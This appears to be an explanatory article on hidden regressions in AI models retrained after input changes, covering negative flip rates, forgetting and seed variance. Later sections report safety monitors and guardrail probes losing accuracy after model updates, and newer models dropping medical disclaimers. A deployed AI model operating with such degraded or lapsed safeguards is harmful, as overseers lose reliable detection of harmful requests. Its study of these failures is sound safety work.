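# Hidden regressions in deployed AI models retrained after a change to their inputs

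## What counts as a hidden regression after an input change

A hidden regression occurs when a new version of an AI model gets something wrong that the previous version got right, and the tests before release don't show it. The word "regression" comes from software engineering, where it means that something worked before an update and stopped working after it. While a programmer can edit some lines of ordinary software and leave the rest as it was, training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights together, so a new version of a model can get better at most things and worse at a few that nobody meant to change. The average score often still goes up, and Sheng and Lu (2026) observe in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that developers judge each release of a leading language model almost entirely by average accuracy.

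Teams often replace a model because its inputs have changed, for example when a carmaker drops a radar or a hospital buys a new scanner. The replacement has to work with the new inputs and still do everything the old model could do with the old ones, including handling rare cases and preserving safety behaviours that barely affect average scores.

### Input pipelines and why teams retrain

The input pipeline is everything between the world and the model's first layer. In a driverless car, that means the sensors and the processing of their signals. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each sensor contributes to the company's driverless taxis: cameras capture the text of signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar (ranging by laser) measures three-dimensional shape, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust.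 Waymo also treats its detailed street maps as an input and updates them continuously, so the pipeline can change without a hardware change.

Sensor hardware also changes. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for the sixth generation of its system. According to Waymo (2026), that generation has less than half as many cameras as the previous one, each with a new 17-megapixel imager. It also has a reworked lidar and new radar algorithms. The company wanted lower costs and a car that could work in harsh winters. It reused driving experience from older hardware to train and validate the models for the new sensors. This is an input change with new training, but Waymo does not report any lost behaviour.

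The software in a language model's pipeline includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces called tokens and gives each one a number for the model to work on. It also includes a chat template, the fixed markers and layout that separate the user's words from the model's own. In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 as a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6. Its updated tokenizer turns the same text into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, and the model accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models did. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) wrote that he thought Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change its tokenizer.

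Teams retrain after such a change because a model's weights fit the numbers it trained on. If a new tokenizer assigns number 5,000 to a different piece of text, whatever the old model learned about that number is now wrong. Some changes are less drastic. Sheng and Lu note that version 0.3 of the Mistral model kept version 0.2's token numbers and only added 768 tokens to the end of the list, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 have unrelated tokenizers. A sharper or relocated camera changes a pedestrian's apparent size and texture in the image, but an unchanged model may still work, though less well.

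Retraining here means any training that produces a replacement for a deployed model, from a short round of fine-tuning to training from scratch. Some teams mix old training data into the new run to preserve old abilities, a practice called rehearsal.

### Changed inputs, changed models, and both at once

Sometimes the input changes and the model stays the same. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested one algorithm on images from three makes of machine. Giving each machine its own threshold, the score above which the software flags an image, cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated version 1.2 of Google's mammography system. During a trial run at 12 sites, the incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration.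 In both studies the weights stayed fixed, so the model had not lost anything it had learned, and changing a threshold could correct at least part of the problem.

In other cases a team retrains the model without changing the form of its inputs. Waymo does this routinely, collecting data from its fleet, labeling it, retraining the model and validating the result in simulation. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, point out that simply retraining on new data introduces new failures, such as a voice assistant suddenly misclassifying a common request. New failures can appear even without new data. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies were equally accurate but disagreed on about a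 tenth of the test images. This makes it hard to attribute a regression to a new sensor or tokenizer, since some cases would probably have broken in any retraining.

In 2022 Tesla stopped fitting ultrasonic sensors, which are short-range detectors, and at the same time introduced a camera-based neural network to replace their inputs, as Electrek (2022) reported. Tesla confirmed that some features would be limited as a result.

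Tesla had dropped radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars the year before. Engadget's *NHTSA pulls driver assist designations for 'Tesla Vision' cars* reports that the cars would be delivered with automatic steering limited to 75 mph and a longer minimum following distance, and might lack Smart Summon and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance until a later software update. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, withdrew its check marks for forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, among others, according to Fortune (2021). The missing check marks are weak evidence of a regression because they don't measure any change in how the cars brake. Tesla announced the feature limits itself, so they don't count as hidden regressions.

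Cars already on the road went through a similar change. Tesla's *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023), a service bulletin, covers Model S cars from 2021 and 2022 with a working radar. Starting with software version 2022.20.9, the driver-assistance and active safety features that had used the radar ran on camera data, and mechanics were to unplug the sensor. This is about as clear a public example of an input change to a deployed system as there is, but the bulletin does not document any retraining or loss of performance.

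Strictly defined, a hidden regression after an input change requires a changed input pipeline, a retrained model and a drop in performance that the release tests missed. Few public cases document all three, so much of the evidence comes from studies of half the problem, either a fixed model on new equipment or a retrained model on familiar inputs.

### Counting what broke

A negative flip is a single test case that goes from right to wrong between two versions of a model. The reverse is a positive flip. In an example from Sheng and Lu, the open model Qwen2.5 chose the correct option, "blue whale", on a multiple-choice question about the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose "howler monkey". *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that negative flips sometimes include cases the model had classified with high confidence.

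In a hypothetical example, a team runs both versions on the same 10,000 test cases. The old version gets 9,000 right and the new one gets 9,200.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

An update might raise a model's accuracy on 10,000 cases from 90% to 92% by fixing 500 errors and breaking 300 cases that the old model got right. The averages would be the same if the update had fixed 200 errors and broken nothing, or fixed all 1,000 old errors and broken 800 other cases, so nobody can tell from the averages how many cases it broke.

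The negative flip rate does tell them apart. Yan and colleagues define it as negative flips divided by all test cases:

negative flip rate = 300 / 10,000 = 3%

Definitions use different denominators, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. Sheng and Lu divide the number of new errors by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 300 / 9,000, or 3.3%. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes two related measures. One is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, here 8,700 of 9,000, or 96.7%. The other is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made, here 500 of 800, or 62.5%. The remaining 37.5% are errors the old version did not make, even though the new version is more accurate overall.

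Yan and colleagues also compare this rate with the rate expected if the two versions made their mistakes independently, which would be 90% × 8%, or 7.2%. The actual 3% is about 42% of that, a ratio they call the relative negative flip rate. This ratio helps when comparing updates whose overall accuracy differs.

None of these figures shows where the broken cases are. A slice is a subset of test cases that share a property, such as night scenes or school buses. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 cases show school buses at night, and 20 of the 300 negative flips are among them. The old version got 45 of the 50 right and the new one gets 25, so accuracy on this slice drops from 90% to 50%. Those 20 flips lower the overall score by only 0.2 percentage points, so the release report shows 92.0% instead of 92.2%. Fifty cases is a small sample, but a drop that large should stop a release, or at least prompt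 a discussion about whether to go ahead.

Teams look for such losses with a regression suite, a stored set of tests run on each new version to check that it still has the earlier behaviour. In the example, a suite would catch the loss only if it included night-time school buses and the team checked the score for those buses separately. So whether a regression is hidden depends on the testing as much as on the model.

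Other checks are closer to real use. In log replay, the team runs the new version on inputs recorded in the field. In shadow mode, the new version runs alongside the live one without acting. In a staged release, a small share of users or vehicles gets the new version first.

An input change makes the table harder to fill in, because the old version often cannot run on the new inputs, nor the new version on the old ones. Each test case then has to be the same situation in the world, such as one sentence passed through both tokenizers or one school bus in front of both sets of sensors. This is easy with text, but testing a car requires a vehicle that carries both sets of sensors or a scene staged twice. A team that has only its old recordings may be unable to fill in the new version's column.

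The table also works only if every answer is clearly right or wrong. Language models with random sampling can give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so Sheng and Lu made both versions always pick the most probable token. Summaries vary in quality by degree, and *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language-model updates, found that a continuous score counts many small declines as negative flips. The table also misses some losses, such as the "robustness negative flip" described in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), in which the new version still classifies the plain input correctly but has lost the old version's resistance to deliberate tampering with it.

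### Lost behaviour and behaviour that was never there

If a self-driving car passes a stopped school bus with flashing lights after an update, the failure is a regression only if the earlier version would have stopped. An incident report that describes only the new version is not enough to determine this. In the table, the 500 cases that both versions got wrong are missing capabilities. They may be more dangerous than the 300 negative flips, but the retraining did not cause them, and restoring the old version would not fix them.

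A retrained model can lose an ability, such as recognising a bus, or a safeguard, such as a warning or a refusal. A lost safeguard is easier to miss because ordinary accuracy tests do not score safeguards. For example, a correct answer to a medical question gets full marks whether or not it includes a note that the software is not a doctor.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted such disclaimers. They put 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images to models from several companies, three times each. For the questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% among 2022 models to 0.97% among 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a comparison within one product is more informative. Successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o attached a disclaimer to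 11.7% of mammogram answers in May 2024, 1.7% in August and none in November. Across the image models, higher diagnostic accuracy went with fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64).

The slices in that study also distinguish lost behaviour from behaviour that was rare to begin with. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its mental-health answers but only 0.3% of its answers on medication safety and drug interactions. A successor that adds none has lost the mental-health disclaimer, but its medication answers have barely changed in this respect. Sharma and colleagues document disclaimers disappearing in newer model versions, but they document no input change and could not determine which design changes caused the decline.

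Opus 4.7 comes closer to the full combination. Anthropic found its safety profile similar overall to that of Opus 4.6. The new model was more honest and better at resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, but "modestly weaker" in one respect: it tended to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice on controlled substances. The release combined a new tokenizer, a new model and a small decline in a safeguard. Anthropic gives no cause for the decline, and its announcement doesn't link it to the tokenizer. The regression also wasn't hidden, because Anthropic found it in its own tests before release.

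Conversely, adding a safeguard can make a model lose old abilities. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model to decline unanswerable questions about images, and uses the negative flip rate to limit how many correct answers the model loses as it becomes more cautious.

All of this assumes that someone has decided what "right" means. If a company removed medical disclaimers on purpose, its own regression suite would count their absence as correct, while a hospital that relied on them would call it a regression. Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed a prompt line asking it to answer without deliberating, but that in the company's tests such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from deliberating at medium effort and above. Anthropic lists this as a behaviour change, but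 a customer whose software combined that line with a tight limit on output length might call it a regression, because the new version can reach the limit before it produces any text.

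## Why retraining on changed inputs can erase rare behaviour

Retraining after an input change can make a model lose its old behaviour in several ways, which need different repairs. The new training data may no longer contain the rare case. Training may also produce a model that handles the case badly even when the data includes it. Fine-tuning can overwrite what earlier training put into the weights. And a better model can make the whole system worse, because engineers fitted other components and safety checks to the old one.

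### Rare cases that don't survive the change of format

When a carmaker replaces a camera, its archive holds only recordings from the old one. It can collect new recordings, convert the old ones to match the new camera, or do both. Rare events take a long time to collect, and conversion may work worst on unusual scenes.

Suppose an archive holds 10 million clips, of which 2,000 show a stopped school bus at night. The conversion software gives usable results for 60% of all clips but only 20% of the bus clips, because it handles glare and flashing lights poorly. The team also records 500,000 clips with the new camera.

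| | All clips | School buses at night |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old archive | 10,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Clips that convert | 6,000,000 | 400 |
| New recordings | 500,000 | 100 |
| New training set | 6,500,000 | 500 |

The new training set is 35% smaller than the old one but has lost 75% of its school buses. A random test set drawn from the same clips under-represents school buses to the same degree. Ten thousand test clips would contain fewer than one school bus on average, so the test score would barely change if the model stopped recognising school buses.

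In *Sensor2Sensor*, Wang, Sun and colleagues at Waymo (2026) describe a generative model that converts ordinary video from dash-cams, phones and other vehicles into simulated sensor logs for a particular target vehicle, so that the company can use rare events from those videos to validate its system. The existence of such a tool suggests that recordings in the wrong format are a real limitation, though it doesn't show that any deployed model lost a behaviour. A weakness of the generated logs for this purpose is that the model has to fill in the lidar data, which a single camera doesn't measure.

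Text is much easier to convert than sensor data, because a team that kept its raw documents can run a new tokenizer over all of them and lose nothing. Lost coverage is therefore mainly a problem for sensor data and for data stored only in processed form.

### Equal test scores, different models

Yan and colleagues' two classifiers were equally accurate but disagreed on many images, which is an example of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out test data. Random details, such as the starting weights, then determine which of these models the team gets.

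Models trained identically on the same data can fail in different ways, so a mismatch between the training data and the world, which people often blame for failures after release, does not fully explain them. An example of such a mismatch is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time on ordinary photographs of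 the same kinds of object.

Their eye-disease experiment more closely resembles a change of equipment. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting weights. The copies' accuracy varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted risks match actual rates of disease) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The experiment included a new input and repeated training, but no copy was retrained for the new camera, and the copies were parallel versions of the model rather than successive ones. Training on images from the new camera would presumably remove some of the variation, but it would do less for a rare condition that those images don't show.

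More recent work has found the same thing in language models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between training runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text on average, stayed fairly stable. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes tasks on which runs split into two groups, one that succeeds and one that fails, even though they differ only in their random seed. In one setting of a counting task, about a quarter of the runs failed. These models are small by current standards, so the amount of variation may differ in the largest ones.

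Underspecification also makes it harder to show that a new version is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes that medical-imaging researchers account for the variation between seeds when they compare two models. A team that trains and tests one replacement has seen only one of the models its process could have produced. Training several and comparing them on rare slices would show how much of a loss is due to chance, but few teams can afford this with a large model.

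### Forgetting, one token at a time

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's old weights to new data, which can make the model lose old abilities. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it does not affect models trained from scratch, which have no earlier abilities to lose. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trace much of the forgetting in language models to the weights that score tokens rarely used in the new text. They retrained models on new text and measured the forgetting, but they kept the tokenizer unchanged, so their experiments do not include a change to the input pipeline itself.

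At each position in a text, the model condenses what came before into a list of numbers, h. Every token t has its own list of the same length, w_t, called its output embedding. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score z_t, then turns the scores into probabilities:

z_t = h · w_t

p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the token that actually comes next is y, the training loss is

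L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

To see how training changes a score, differentiate L with respect to z_t. The second term contributes p_t for every token, and the first contributes −1 for the correct token only. Since z_t changes with w_t at the rate h, the gradient is

∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1[t = y]) h

where 1[t = y] equals 1 if t is the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

Training moves weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. For the correct token, the bracket is negative, so w_t moves towards h and the token becomes more likely in similar contexts. For every other token, the bracket is p_t, which is positive, so w_t moves away from h and the token becomes less likely. A token that sometimes occurs in the new text is pushed back up when it appears, but nothing offsets the downward pushes on a token that never occurs.

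The pushes also point in similar directions, because the h vectors of different contexts are similar. In three models that Han and colleagues retrained on Korean, a single direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the squared distance moved by the embeddings of tokens absent from the new text, compared with 3% to 13% for tokens common in it.

Each push is tiny, since p_t is close to zero for a token that doesn't fit the context. It would do little damage if weights moved in proportion to their gradients, but language models commonly train with a method called Adam, which rescales each step. Leaving out a term called weight decay, which made little difference in the tests, the step is

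step = −η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If the gradient stays at the same value g, then m is about g and √v is about the size of g, so their ratio is about 1 in size and the weight moves by about η however small g is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m averages out to nearly zero and the weight hardly moves. Absent tokens have small gradients that keep the same sign, so Adam moves their weights by almost η at each step.

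This also suggests raising ε to 10⁻⁴ as a remedy. ε is then much larger than an absent token's gradient, and the two no longer cancel. The table shows the calculation for two steady gradients of about the sizes found in the experiments.

| Weight | Gradient size | Step with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step with ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Output embedding of an absent token | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 83% of η | 0.05% of η |
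| Weight in the main body of the network | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.95% of η | 17% of η |

Han and colleagues raise ε only for the output embeddings, so the rest of the network learns as before.

The researchers measure forgetting as the rise in average loss, in nats, on the kinds of text the model already knew. A rise of 0.657 nats means that the probability of the correct next token roughly halves, on a geometric average. They also define a "vocabulary deficiency", which a team can calculate before retraining, as the share of positions in the old kinds of text where the next token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new training text. For Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, the deficiency was 33.9% when the new text was mathematics, 55.9% for code and 63.2% for Korean. Forgetting was 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657 nats respectively.

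The jump for Korean is partly an artefact, because that run used a learning rate more than three times as high as the other two. In a separate run at the higher rate, training on code caused 0.325 nats of forgetting, so at matched rates Korean caused about twice as much forgetting as code, rather than eight times. The order was the same in the two other models tested, but deficiency did not reliably predict the amount of forgetting across models.

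Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time during retraining to find where the forgetting happened. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings and did not reduce what the models learned from the new text. Freezing the equivalent input-embedding weights prevented almost none, which fits the derivation, since an input embedding changes only when its token occurs. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network prevented 0.4% to 12.3%.

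Raising ε removed 39.4% to 67.9% of forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The range excludes an eighth model, the smallest, which was unstable at its best learning rate. In two of six runs of Pythia-410M on Korean, raising ε recovered little and the model learned less Korean.

Repairing the embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. By then, other changes in the same embeddings had begun to compensate for the drift. Removing the shared drift didn't restore the old abilities and made the model worse at the new text, while removing the other changes made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as bad. A team therefore has to apply this remedy during training, before it knows what the model would lose without it.

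Most of these results concern average loss, not specific rare behaviours such as refusals or responses to rare driving scenes. In a side check on five ordinary benchmarks, Pythia-6.9B's average score fell by 3.2 points after training on mathematics with the default ε, and by 0.5 points with a raised ε. The explanation applies best when the new text has a different vocabulary. When the models trained on English instructions, most of the forgetting that freezing could prevent was in the body of the network, and raising ε there made one of two models learn less. Freezing the attention layers also removed a lot of forgetting in some runs, but the experiments do not establish why.

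Any classifier trained with this loss has the same gradient in its last layer, including an image model with a "school bus" class. If a conversion removes every school bus image from the training set, each remaining image pushes that class's score down. This follows from the algebra, but Han and colleagues tested only language models.

### Rehearsal

Rehearsal, which mixes old training data into the retraining, can restore the training signal that maintains rare behaviour. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. The paper also summarises *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), in which Kotha and Liang found that old data can even help a model learn the new task.

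Including a small amount of old data in retraining can prevent much of the forgetting. In Han and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, making 1% of the training data old text reduced forgetting by 27.7%, raising ε reduced it by 69.5%, and doing both reduced it by 79.8%. On OLMo-2-1B, the reductions were 38.4%, 42.9% and 74.4%. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that too much old data limits how much the model can learn from the new data. It also reports that substitute text, or text the model generates itself, can help when the original data is unavailable.

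After a change of sensor, rehearsal has the first problem again, because the old data must be available in the new format. It also protects rare cases poorly if the team picks old examples at random. A 1% sample of the 10-million-clip archive would contain only about 20 of its 2,000 night-time school buses, before any losses in conversion. It makes more sense to choose rehearsal data by slice and include every rare case that converts, although this only helps with cases someone has labelled.

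### Components that depend on each other's mistakes

A deployed model usually passes its output to something else. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls the result entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Removing one of a model's inputs can change how much weight training gives to all the others, and one model can come to depend on another's errors.

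Suppose a car's distance estimator always reads 10% short, and the braking software has learned to compensate by dividing by 0.9. If a pedestrian is 50 metres away, the estimator gives 45 metres and the braking software corrects it to 50. A new camera and a retrained estimator then give the correct distance of 50 metres, so the estimator does better on every test of its own accuracy. But the braking software still divides by 0.9, so it treats the pedestrian as nearly 56 metres away and brakes too late.

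Retraining the downstream component as well would solve the problem in this example, but it doesn't always work. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed, in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images, that improving one model can make a system worse even after the models that depend on it have been retrained. Retraining everything is also expensive, and *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares it with lightweight conversions that make a new perception model's output usable by an existing driving policy.

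*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) measured how often better perception leads to worse decisions. Across ten pairs of object detectors, when researchers replaced a driving system's detector with a better one, between 37% and 52% of the braking decisions that changed got worse. The percentages exclude decisions that the swap didn't change, so the system could still have improved overall. These negative flips are in the system's decisions and would not show up in the detector's own score.

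Language-model software has the same problem. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) describes a customer-service pipeline in which a later step had adapted to GPT-4o mini returning item names instead of catalogue numbers, so improving the earlier step could disrupt the wording that the later one relied on. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that, on the AstaBench benchmark, putting a leading model into existing research agents modestly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialised ones worse. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that workarounds for an old model's weaknesses could hold back a stronger one. In all these cases the behaviour depended on the whole system, so testing the new model alone would have missed its loss.

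### Safeguards set for the old model

Failures in safety checks, one kind of downstream component, are easy to overlook because the main model still works. Sculley and colleagues warned in 2015 that a manually chosen threshold may no longer be valid after a model updates. Recent studies have measured this for activation monitors, small classifiers that use a language model's internal numbers to flag harmful requests.

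Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained monitors on two models, then updated the models without changing the monitors. Storing the weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, caused large drops in monitor performance in about 1% to 3% of tests, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning. Monitors for private information were affected most, while those that separated unsafe requests from similar but harmless ones were affected much less. New monitors trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still contained the relevant information in a changed form. In a further test, converting the new internal numbers to the old ones repaired all 111 failed monitors without new labels.

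*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) makes that result look less reassuring. Duan mainly judged monitors by ranking, meaning how reliably harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. A monitor in use also has a threshold above which it flags prompts. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model. In the worst case, the update from the basic Mistral-7B to its instruction-following version, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Between two later versions of the same model, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The ranking score hardly changed in either case.

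Over 18 such comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. All 18 would have passed Duan's main criteria. Converting the internal numbers back preserved the ranking but often left the flagging rate far from its target. In nine comparisons, Shire and Kim chose a new threshold using harmless prompts saved from before the update, which brought the rate back to within about 2% of its target. The monitor may still catch fewer harmful prompts than before. After the worst-case Mistral update, it caught 35.1% of them at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before.

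*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers with every model update, after finding that simulated changes of only 1% to 2% could make them useless. Simulated noise is weaker evidence than a real update. Results with real updates suggest that setting a new threshold is sometimes enough, but either fix requires someone to know that the safeguard needs checking.

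In three of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the prompt format changed along with the weights, so they are unusually close to a full case of retraining on changed inputs. One compared an early version of OLMo-2 that read plain text with a successor that read messages in a chat template. The monitor flagged nearly six times as many harmless prompts after the update, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the template from that of the new weights.

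## Experiments comparing old and new versions of a model

Most controlled experiments that compare old and new versions of a model case by case date from 2019 or later. In nearly all of them, both versions receive the same images, text or audio, so the experiments measure regressions after retraining with no change to the input pipeline. They show how many of the old version's correct answers become wrong after an ordinary update, and test ways to reduce that number.

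### The early studies

The early work was motivated by concern for people who rely on a model. A doctor who has learned to trust a system's advice on elderly patients may not notice that a more accurate version makes mistakes on those patients. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game in which online workers sorted objects with help from an AI adviser that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and working out the answer alone earned nothing. Always accepting the advice would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could make money only by learning which objects the adviser got wrong.

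Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the new version made no new errors. If it made new errors, they had to learn its weaknesses again, and so did worse than workers whose adviser had not changed.

Bansal and colleagues also trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. In the worst case, a simple model of hospital deaths, the new version ranked patients by risk better than the old one but was right on only 40% of the cases the old one had got right. In the best of the six updates, the figure was 76%. A model trained on 200 examples probably gets many answers right by luck, so an update to a mature product should lose fewer correct answers.

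Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, found that a retrained model can lose correct answers even without new data. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on credit-risk records, then retrained it with a different random seed. Both versions were right about 70.5% of the time, but the second got wrong 5.5% of the cases the first got right, a negative flip rate of about 3.9%. The affected cases differed between pairs of runs, and over many pairs about 800 of the 1,973 test cases flipped at least once.

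In their character-recognition experiment, the researchers trained the old version on 4,960 clean images of letters and digits. They trained the new one on 24,800 images, after swapping some labels between "0" and "o" and between "i" and "l" to imitate careless human labelling. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital Z fell from 79% to 21%, although the researchers had not changed its labels. If a fraud filter looked for the fake company name "Nlke", the estimated chance of misreading at least one character would rise from 55% to 86%.

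Checking each class separately would have exposed that problem, but it can miss others. In a test on film reviews, Srivastava and colleagues corrupted the labels of comedy reviews only. At some noise levels, the new version got better at recognising both positive and negative reviews overall but worse at classifying comedy reviews.

Yan and colleagues made the same measurements on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When they trained the same small network, ResNet-18, twice, its error rate stayed at about 30%, but 6.44% of the test images went from correctly to incorrectly classified. Replacing it with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate by 4.4 percentage points, but 4.89% of the images still changed in this way. Starting the new version from the old one's weights didn't prevent these negative flips either. They tended to occur on images about which models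 were uncertain, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate those images from the rest, so a team could not reliably predict which images an updated model would newly misclassify.

### Language tasks

Language models had the same problem. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced BERT-base, a language model often fine-tuned for classification, with several newer or larger models. Across the updates they tabulated, at least 1.98% of cases went from right to wrong, while accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points on average. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, moving to BERT-large raised accuracy by 0.35 points but made 2.82% of cases go from right to wrong, about eight times the gain in accuracy.

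Tasks with more complicated answers, such as parsing a sentence's grammar, are no safer from regressions. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports a negative flip rate of at least 1.55% from changes as small as a new random seed. In some updates, the old version had not made about three in ten of the new version's errors. The lowest published rates come from easy tasks. In *ELODI* (2022), Zhao, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base twice to sort news articles into four topics, and only 0.93% of the articles flipped.

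| Update without any remedy | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 trained again (Yan and colleagues) | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 (Yan and colleagues) | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Photographs of species, ResNet-18 fine-tuned again (Yan and colleagues) | 40.69% | 41.06% | 7.77% |
| ImageNet, 500 categories extended to 1,000, scored on the original 500 (*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*) | 25.55% | 28.40% | 9.15% |
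| Paraphrase detection, BERT-base to ELECTRA (Xie and colleagues) | 13.97% | 13.97% | 5.39% |
| Duplicate questions, BERT-base to BERT-large (Xie and colleagues) | 9.24% | 8.89% | 2.82% |
| News topics, BERT-base fine-tuned again (Zhao and colleagues) | 5.95% | 5.95% | 0.93% |

The negative flip rate can't exceed the new version's error rate, which partly explains why it is lower on easier tasks. The reported rates are also averages over whole test sets, and most of the studies do not report which kinds of input the negative flips came from.

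### Better parts, worse systems

Improving one component can make a whole system worse. *Reducing System-Level Regression Errors for Machine Learning Systems via Retrieval-Enhanced Ensemble* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier work by Takanobu and colleagues, involving ConvLab, a widely used research platform for dialogue systems that carry out tasks for a user. Replacing the state tracker, which records what the user has asked for, with a newer model raised the tracker's accuracy from 96.44% to 96.92%, but the share of conversations in which the whole system succeeded fell from 27.8% to 22.4%. If both versions were run on the same 1,000 conversations, at least 54 that succeeded with the old tracker would fail with the new one. The components that read the tracker's output received different input without being retrained, which may explain the drop, though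 the figures alone don't establish the cause.

Cao and colleagues studied the effect in a system that answers spoken questions. A speech recogniser transcribes the question, and a separate model finds the answer in a paragraph of text. The researchers updated the recogniser in seven ways without changing the answering model. Transcripts that were worse than the old recogniser's caused fewer than 20% of the system's regressions. In one update, fine-tuning the recogniser on spoken questions cut its word error rate from 31.17% to 17.08%. No test transcript got worse by the study's measure, but 1.9% of the system's answers did.

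Part of this comes from counting a transcript as a regression only if it got worse by at least 0.3 errors per word. One new mistake in a ten-word question adds only 0.1, but it can easily change the answer if it is in a name. A team that tests components separately would have the same problem, since it has to choose a threshold without knowing which words matter later on.

### Remedies that use the old model

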